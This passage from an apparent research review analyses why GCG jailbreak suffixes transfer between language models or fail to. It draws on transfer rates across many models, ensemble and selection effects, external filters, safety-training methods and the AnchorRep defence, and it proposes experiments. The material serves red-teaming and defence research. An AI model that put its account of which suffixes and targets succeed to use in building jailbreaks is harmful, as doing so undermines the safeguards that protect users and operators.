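The suffix accounts for 63% of the effect in the source model but only 35% in the target. Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix overfits the source model's parameters, so the target model's attention returns to the harmful words. The figures support only part of this, because the request as a whole recovers influence in the target but the harmful words don't regain their prominence within it. These two words make up 40% of the request's share, which is what they would contribute if all five words counted equally, compared with 58% before the suffix is added.

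Lin and colleagues also swapped the two halves of the suffix, which reduced its share in the source model from 63% to 40%. This shows that the suffix's effect depends on word order. But a suffix that exploited only weaknesses the models share could also depend on word order, so the test doesn't show that the effect is specific to the source model.

A broader comparison is more favourable to their account. They added up the differences in token importance between the source and target models over a standard set of harmful requests, and the total was about 40% larger for GCG suffixes than for readable jailbreaks written by another language model. Length doesn't seem to explain this, since the readable jailbreak in their example was much longer than the suffix.

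Their transfer results show that overfitting can't fully explain whether a suffix transfers. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama 2 13B and 1.7% to Llama 3.1 8B, but on 92.3% of requests to Vicuna 13B. These rates come from phrase matching, which overstates success, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. The search and source model were the same in all three cases, so transfer also depends on how easy the target model is to jailbreak.

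These tests leave out ensemble optimization, so they can't show that it fixes the overfitting. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that GCG's success rate on GPT-4 is 46.9% under its best settings, compared with 27.2% in their main test. We can't credit joint optimization with the difference, because the higher figure is identical to the one Zou and colleagues got by trying several suffixes in turn.

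### Does further optimization make a suffix more specific?

A search that overfits should at some point improve the suffix on its source models while making it worse on other models. Zou and colleagues saw this in the run where transfer rose and then fell. That run used four source models, so using several models did not prevent overfitting. This is consistent with the linear illustration, where half of the attack's squared length is still private with four source models.

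Wertheizer and colleagues looked for a similar effect across requests by taking suffixes optimized for one harmful request to Mistral 7B and using them unchanged on unrelated requests to the same model. The suffixes worked 51.3% of the time, and poorly optimized ones worked about as often as well-optimized ones. The researchers infer that the suffixes exploit a common direction rather than the details of one request.

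This result concerns universality, so it can't show how suffixes transfer between models. It does suggest that a search may find something general early and gain little from further optimization. Mistral is also easy to jailbreak, and many different strings may work.

### When more source models do not help

Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 search with one, two and four source models, optimizing three suffixes for each set. Transfer was inconsistent for all three sets, and no set produced an average gain on three of the preference-optimized targets. Even MPT-7B, which had no preference optimization, was vulnerable to suffixes from only two of the sets. The suffixes that Gupta and colleagues optimized on pairs of vision-language models also transferred inconsistently.

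Despite these failures, the models may have something in common that the joint search didn't find. Two of three suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimized on both sizes of Llama 2 didn't work on either of those models. They gave every search the same time limit, and each step takes longer with more source models, so the joint searches may have completed fewer steps.

The source models' gradients can also point the search in different directions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that this can lead a joint attack on image classifiers to a poor solution. They improved transfer by reducing the effect of these differences. Transfer therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on what the source models share.

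### Shared structure or more search?

Some of the apparent benefit of using several models may come from selecting the best suffix. Suppose the success rates of suffixes from one source model vary by luck between 0 and 40% on some target, with every value equally likely. The average suffix succeeds 20% of the time, but the best of four succeeds 32% on average. A researcher who reports only the best one will see a gain of 12 percentage points without any joint optimization.

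Trying several suffixes on each request raises the rate further. For PaLM-2, three of the suffixes in the 2023 results succeeded on 31.7%, 36.1% and 14.4% of requests. If they succeeded independently, at least one would work on 63% of requests. Zou and colleagues measured 66.0% with four suffixes. They call this an ensemble too, but it combines finished suffixes, so it doesn't show whether a joint search finds better ones.

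An experiment could separate these effects by giving a single source model the same search effort as the ensemble. With four source models, A to D, the comparison would need three conditions that cost about the same:

| Condition | Searches | Choice of suffix |
|---|---|---|
| More search on one model | Four on A | Best on new requests to A |
| Selection across models | Four on A | Best on new requests to A, B, C and D |
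| Joint optimization | One on A, B, C and D together | The suffix it produces |

The researchers would test the chosen suffixes on the same unseen targets and repeat the procedure many times. They would also use B, C and D in turn as the single source, in case one of them is a better source than the others.

If extra search on one model produced suffixes that transferred as well as jointly optimized ones, search effort would explain the gain. If suffixes optimized on one model and then selected by testing them on others transferred as well as jointly optimized ones, and better than those from extra search alone, the benefit would come from the selection step. That would still be evidence of shared structure, because success on some models can help predict success on an unseen one only if the models have something in common. Joint optimization would have to beat both alternatives to show that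 it finds common weaknesses that a search on one model tends to miss.

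## Why transfer fails against some models

An explanation of transfer has to account for failures as well as successes. Meade and colleagues document such failures across 13 open models. Adding source models did not help against three of the preference-optimized targets they tested.

### Thirteen open models

Six of the 13 models had received safety training with preference optimization, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had not. Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes on each of three sets of source models from the 2023 experiment, all drawn from Vicuna and Guanaco. They tested each suffix on the same 25 harmful requests used to optimize it, so the test measured transfer to new models but not to new requests. To judge the responses, they used Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies exchanges as safe or unsafe,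 instead of phrase matching.

On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling 7B-beta, the average gain from adding a suffix to the requests was zero. The study counts negative differences as zero, so none of the nine suffixes increased the number of harmful answers on any of these models. Some models without preference optimization were vulnerable. For example, suffixes from Vicuna worked on Guanaco 7B. But transfer sometimes failed on OpenChat 3.5, which also had no preference optimization.

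Meade and colleagues then ran the search on the six preference-optimized models, individually and in three pairs. None of these searches produced suffixes that worked consistently on other models. Suffixes from Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

Meade, Patel and Reddy claim that GCG doesn't reliably (in most runs) find suffixes that transfer to preference-optimized models, and that the suffixes it does find don't work on most other models. They do not claim that no suffix can transfer to a preference-optimized model. They tried only GCG and stopped each search after 24 hours. They also reproduced some of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title and disputes the belief that suffixes are "highly" transferable,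 whereas the 2024 version used the word "universally".

### Three reasons for a failed transfer

A suffix can fail on a target model because the search never found a strong suffix on the source model. A suffix that works on the source can also fail because the target processes it differently and refuses. In a third case, the target may comply, but a separate filter may block the exchange. We can learn how the two models differ only from the second case.

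The two Llama 2 failures probably have different causes. On Llama 2 13B, the three suffixes optimized on that model produced an average gain of only 4 percentage points. Two of them produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests. Suffixes this weak would probably fail on the 7B model no matter how similar the two models were.

The search on Llama 2 7B can do much better. In the replication of the 2023 experiment, its suffixes worked on half of the requests on average, so their failure on the 13B model is more informative. The two models use the same tokenizer and chat template, so both receive the suffix as the same tokens in the same setting, and the difference must come from the weights. In the worked example from Lin and colleagues, which used the same pair, the suffix also had much less influence on the 13B model.

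With a larger set of results, we can distinguish targets that resist all suffixes from targets that resist only suffixes optimized on other models. Wertheizer and colleagues optimized a separate GCG suffix for each of 100 harmful requests on each of 19 models, then tried nearly all of these suffixes on every other model. The table shows success rates in percent for seven of the targets.

| Target | Its own suffixes | Suffixes from other models |
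|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 0 to 1 |
| Gemma 7B | 17 | 0 to 4 |
| Qwen 7B | 54 | 0 to 12 |
| Yi 6B | 67 | 7 to 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 19 to 38 |
| NeuralChat 7B | 81 | 60 to 82 |

Suffixes optimized on Llama 3 worked against it about as rarely as suffixes optimized on other models. (In another test in the same paper, its own suffixes succeeded 5% of the time.) GCG could hardly find a weakness in Llama 3 even with full access, so no special difference from the source models is needed to explain why transfer failed. Qwen has weaknesses that GCG can exploit, since its own suffixes worked more than half the time, but suffixes from other models mostly failed against it. Llama 2 and Gemma show the same pattern at lower rates. These three models are the best evidence that a suffix can depend on weaknesses the target doesn't share.

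NeuralChat complied at least 60% of the time whichever model the suffix came from. It complied 73% of the time with suffixes from Llama 3, which had almost never worked on Llama 3 itself. NeuralChat may answer many of these requests without a suffix, in which case the high rates would not reflect transfer.

### What a closed system hides

Companies often place filters around a model. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, distinguish guards that read the prompt before the model runs from guards that read the prompt together with the model's answer. Either can make an attack fail when the model itself would have complied. If c is the share of attempts on which the model would comply, and b is the share of those that a filter blocks, an outside tester measures

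observed success rate = c × (1 − b).

Suppose one model would comply with 40% of attempts, but its filter blocks 95% of those attempts. A second model complies with 2% and has no filter. Both systems have an observed success rate of 2%, although the suffix transfers well to the first model and hardly at all to the second. The tester sees only the final text, and a refusal written by the model can look the same as one inserted by a filter.

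Suffixes are also unusually easy to filter because they are often unreadable strings, which have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a perplexity filter sometimes stopped more jailbreaks than the other guards, but it wrongly rejected 12% of harmless prompts, compared with about 2% for the others. A company could use such a filter to block most suffixes without making its model any less vulnerable to them. Because fluent jailbreaks would still get through, the model itself could falsely appear to resist suffixes in particular.

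For these reasons, Meade and colleagues draw few conclusions from their own results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They add that a company may have changed a model to resist known suffixes without announcing the change, and that outsiders don't know the model's system prompt.

More recent results are also hard to interpret. Nurlanov and colleagues' suffixes worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on a GPT-4 model, and the strings in the 2026 prompt-injection tests almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better safety training, filters, or larger differences from the source model would each produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the low rates which explanation of transfer is right. A company could measure the model's resistance separately from the filter's effect by recording the model's answers before any filter acts on them. Outside researchers can do the same with an open model and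 their own filter.

### Resistance comes mostly from later training

With open models, researchers can ask what makes the model itself resist. Meade and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B Chat with three models that they fine-tuned from the same base model, using only example answers:

- DistilLlama2 learned from Llama 2 7B Chat's own answers to users' conversations.
- Saferpaca learned from general instructions plus a few hundred safety examples.
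- SelfAlign learned from answers that a base model had generated by following written guidelines.

Without a suffix, all three usually refused harmful requests. Averaged over five sets of these requests, they gave harmful answers to 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8%, compared with 0.0% for Llama 2 7B Chat. But GCG found effective suffixes for them within the first few steps, while it made much slower progress on Llama 2 7B Chat. Meade and colleagues also tried suffixes from 21 sets of source models. Even suffixes from the best set hardly affected Llama 2 7B Chat, whereas many suffixes transferred to Saferpaca.

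All four models have the same pretraining data, tokenizer and starting weights, so Llama 2 7B Chat's resistance to suffixes must come from its later training. DistilLlama2 learned to refuse plain harmful requests almost as often as its teacher, but it did not acquire the teacher's resistance to suffixes. This counts against the view that similar behaviour is enough for transfer, because two models can respond almost identically to plain harmful requests and very differently once a suffix is added.

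Preference optimization isn't necessarily what protects the resistant models. Llama 2 7B Chat also had far more extensive safety training than the three fine-tuned models. In Wertheizer and colleagues' results, a Starling 7B model complied with 34 to 78% of requests carrying suffixes from other models, although Starling 7B-beta had resisted every suffix in the experiment with Vicuna and Guanaco. The two studies used different judges and may have used different versions of Starling. Their attacks also differed, and it is easier to make a suffix that works on a single request than one that works on 25.

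### How the training method changes refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training methods more directly. They trained each of three base models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe to the examples. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 readable jailbreak prompts that succeeded and, in brackets, the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model wrongly refused.

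| Base model | No safety training | Example answers | Answers with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 (6.0) | 47.8 (59.6) | 45.3 (42.8) | 21.8 (34.4) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.1 (0.4) | 44.2 (36.0) | 38.6 (0.8) | 3.4 (31.6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 (17.2) | 35.3 (62.4) | 36.6 (24.0) | 18.8 (32.0) |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate on all three base models. It also led to fewer wrongful refusals than plain imitation, so its advantage doesn't come from refusing everything that looks suspicious. However, the imitation models trained on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the ORPO models trained on about 11,000 prompts that apparently all came from the safety dataset. A larger share of safety examples could account for some of ORPO's advantage.

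Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how each model computes a refusal. Each training method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. Because each comparison is between models trained from the same weights, these differences are less likely to be an artefact of mismatched coordinates than differences between unrelated models would be.

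They also used activation patching to find which components influence refusal. In the Llama model trained by plain imitation, one late attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal (−0.33 on their scale). Its effect was weaker after training with reasoning (−0.20) and weakest after ORPO (−0.15), where a spread of feed-forward blocks mattered more. This might suggest that models resist jailbreaks better when refusal doesn't depend heavily on one attention head, but the Gemma results don't fit that explanation. Gemma's refusal circuits were spread evenly over many components after both plain imitation and ORPO, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time on one model and 3.4% on the other.

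None of these tests used optimized suffixes or measured transfer. The nine trained models would suit such an experiment. The refusal-direction view predicts that, among models built from the same base, suffixes should transfer better between the versions trained by plain imitation and by ORPO than from either to the version trained with reasoning. If a model's general representation of text matters more, all three versions should be vulnerable to many of the same suffixes, provided that training hasn't changed that representation much.

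Less extensive training can also make a model resistant. Du and colleagues stopped GCG on their models by training small adapters.

### Moving a model away from its likely attackers

If suffixes transfer because models represent text alike, making a model's representations less like those of potential source models should protect it. AnchorRep, a defence by Wertheizer and colleagues, applies this principle by training adapters for the model. The training pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model (the "anchor") and toward refusal. It also keeps the model's activations and next-token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original ones. It uses only 30 harmful prompts and no suffixes.

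Wertheizer and colleagues tested suffixes from 20 source models on five defended models. Transfer to Mistral 7B fell steeply. However, after the researchers checked the judge's decisions by hand, the transfer rates for the other four models were below 3% even without the defence, so only the Mistral result gives much evidence about the defence's effect.

That result shows that the whole procedure works, but the shared-representation view concerns only the objective that pushes the models apart. Wertheizer and colleagues varied that objective's weight on Mistral and kept the other weights fixed.

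| Weight on pushing apart | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Success of transferred suffixes (%) | Change in refusals of borderline requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.58 | 0.0 | +32.4 |
| Low | 0.54 | 0.0 | +76.4 |
| Chosen | 0.28 | 1.1 | +4.1 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.5 | +49.0 |

Transfer was close to zero at every weight, so varying the weight gives no more evidence about the effect of similarity than removing the term did. The number of wrongful refusals did change, rising far less at the chosen weight than at any other. Wertheizer and colleagues report that pushing the models apart also works without the other objectives, but at the strength needed for full protection it damaged the model's answers to harmless prompts. A model that can no longer write coherently is hard to jailbreak whether or not similarity affects transfer.

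Their comparison of anchors is more informative, because if distance from the source model protects the target, the anchor's suffixes should lose the most. This happened in a preliminary round on Mistral with Qwen as the anchor, where success fell by 45 percentage points for Qwen's suffixes, 29 for those of other models and 21 for Mistral's own. With Phi-2 as the anchor, however, success fell by only 17 points for Phi-2's suffixes and by 68 for Mistral's own.

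The researchers also tried using a model's own undefended copy as its anchor. On Vicuna, this reduced the success of other models' suffixes by 8 points, more than any of the three other anchors did. Moving Vicuna away from its own starting point seems to have protected it at least as well as moving it away from another model. Suffixes may depend on a precise arrangement of the target's activations that almost any large enough change disrupts.

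The defence barely changes similarity on harmless prompts, where the defended Mistral model still had a CKA of 0.97 with its anchor. Angell and colleagues also measured similarity on harmless prompts, though with a different measure. In the defended model, this kind of similarity remained high while transfer nearly disappeared. As with refusal training, a change in how the model handles harmful requests outweighed its general resemblance to other models.

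When attacks on defended models failed, the models often gave fluent answers instead of refusing. These answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable; some described invented devices, for example. Wertheizer and colleagues call this "hollow compliance". The suffix may have suppressed refusal in the target model just as it did in the source model, with the attack failing at a later stage.

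### From large models to small ones

Cai and colleagues studied transfer from large models to small ones, a direction attackers rarely need. They wanted to use small "draft" models to detect jailbreaks early. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a small one, a system can run the prompt on the small model first and check its answers before passing the prompt to the large model. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and tried them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion.

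GCG prompts transferred best, reaching a transfer rate of 0.88 on two of the smallest models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. Prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks, peaked at 0.53 and mostly stayed below 0.2. This is surprising if suffixes exploit the quirks of one model while readable jailbreaks exploit what all models have learned.

The transfer rate is hard to interpret because the paper's formula counts an attempt as a transfer only if the prompt succeeds on both the large model and the small one. If a method succeeds on the large model 40% of the time and the small model complies with everything, the rate is 0.4, even though every prompt that worked on the large model also worked on the small one. AutoDAN's low rates may therefore partly reflect failures on the large models.

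A simpler possible explanation for GCG's high rates is that the small models refuse very little. OPT-125M is a pretrained model from 2022 and may have few refusals for a suffix to overcome. Cai and colleagues compared the jailbreak prompts with ordinary harmless prompts, which almost never led to unsafe answers, but not with the same harmful requests without a jailbreak. They also found that GCG's transfer rate was high throughout the search and didn't consistently rise as the search continued. If the suffixes were responsible, the rate should have been lower early on, before the search had improved them much. Whether the suffixes were responsible matters a great deal for explaining transfer but hardly matters for the defence, because a draft model only needs to react differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

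The study did not test transfer from small models to large ones, but other experiments suggest that this is harder. Strings from a small Qwen model rarely worked on GPT-5, and the suffix that imitated an edit to Gemma 2 2B's activations had almost no effect on Gemma 2 9B. If transfer really is harder in this direction, similar neighbourhoods or behaviour can't explain it alone, because similarity is the same in both directions. Similar refusal directions could not explain the Llama–Qwen asymmetry that Ball and colleagues found for the same reason. The refusal-direction view could explain the difference if small models need a smaller push before they comply. Attention hijacking is possible in transformers of any size, so it could explain the difference only if it is easier in small ones.

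Of the possible explanations, common ancestry fits the results worst. Two of the small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, come from the same families as two of the large ones, but the highest success rates were on OPT and SmolLM, which are related to none of the large models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because SmolLM2-135M is the same size as SmolLM-135M and comes from the same series, yet it was much less vulnerable.

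### Looking inside a target that resists

Success rates alone can't show why an open model resists transferred suffixes. The most useful measurement would be of the resistant model's internal activations while it processes a suffix that works on the model it was optimized on. Llama 2 7B would be a good model to test. Suffixes optimized on Mistral worked on Mistral 69% of the time but on Llama 2 only 1% of the time. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 worked on it 23% of the time, so researchers could compare failed transfers with successful attacks inside the same model.

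Researchers would run each harmful request through Llama 2 alone, with a random string of the same length, with Mistral's suffix, and with one of Llama 2's own successful suffixes. At the chat-template tokens, they would measure how much the added string dominates the attention output and how far it shifts the request away from Llama 2's refusal direction. Because every measurement is made within Llama 2, they would not need to compare coordinates between models.

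| Dominance of Mistral's suffix in Llama 2 | Push, compared with Llama 2's own successful suffixes | Likely reason for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or none | The suffix doesn't capture attention in this model |
| High | Little or none | The suffix captures attention, but what it contributes doesn't oppose refusal |
| High | Clearly present, but smaller | The suffix works in the same way, but this model needs a larger push |
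| High | Equally large | Something other than this direction sustains the refusal |

The first result would support the attention explanation, which says that a target should resist a suffix that can't hijack it. The second would mean that hijacking alone is not enough for transfer. The third would mean that the two models share a weakness and differ mainly in how strongly they refuse. The last would fit the earlier finding that Llama 2 with its default system prompt kept refusing most requests even after researchers removed its refusal direction.

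Interventions could test these explanations. If the push is too small, artificially increasing it along the refusal direction should make Mistral's suffixes work on Llama 2, with a smaller addition than random strings need. Hijacking suppression could provide the reverse test, by scaling down a vulnerable model's strongest attention contributions. If the model then resists, it should show the low dominance of the first row.

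Some of the necessary data may already exist. To analyse transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, Ball and colleagues had to measure the push that Qwen's suffixes cause in Llama 3.2, where those suffixes almost always failed. Comparing the average size of that push with the average size of the push from Llama 3.2's own successful suffixes would not require any successful transfer.
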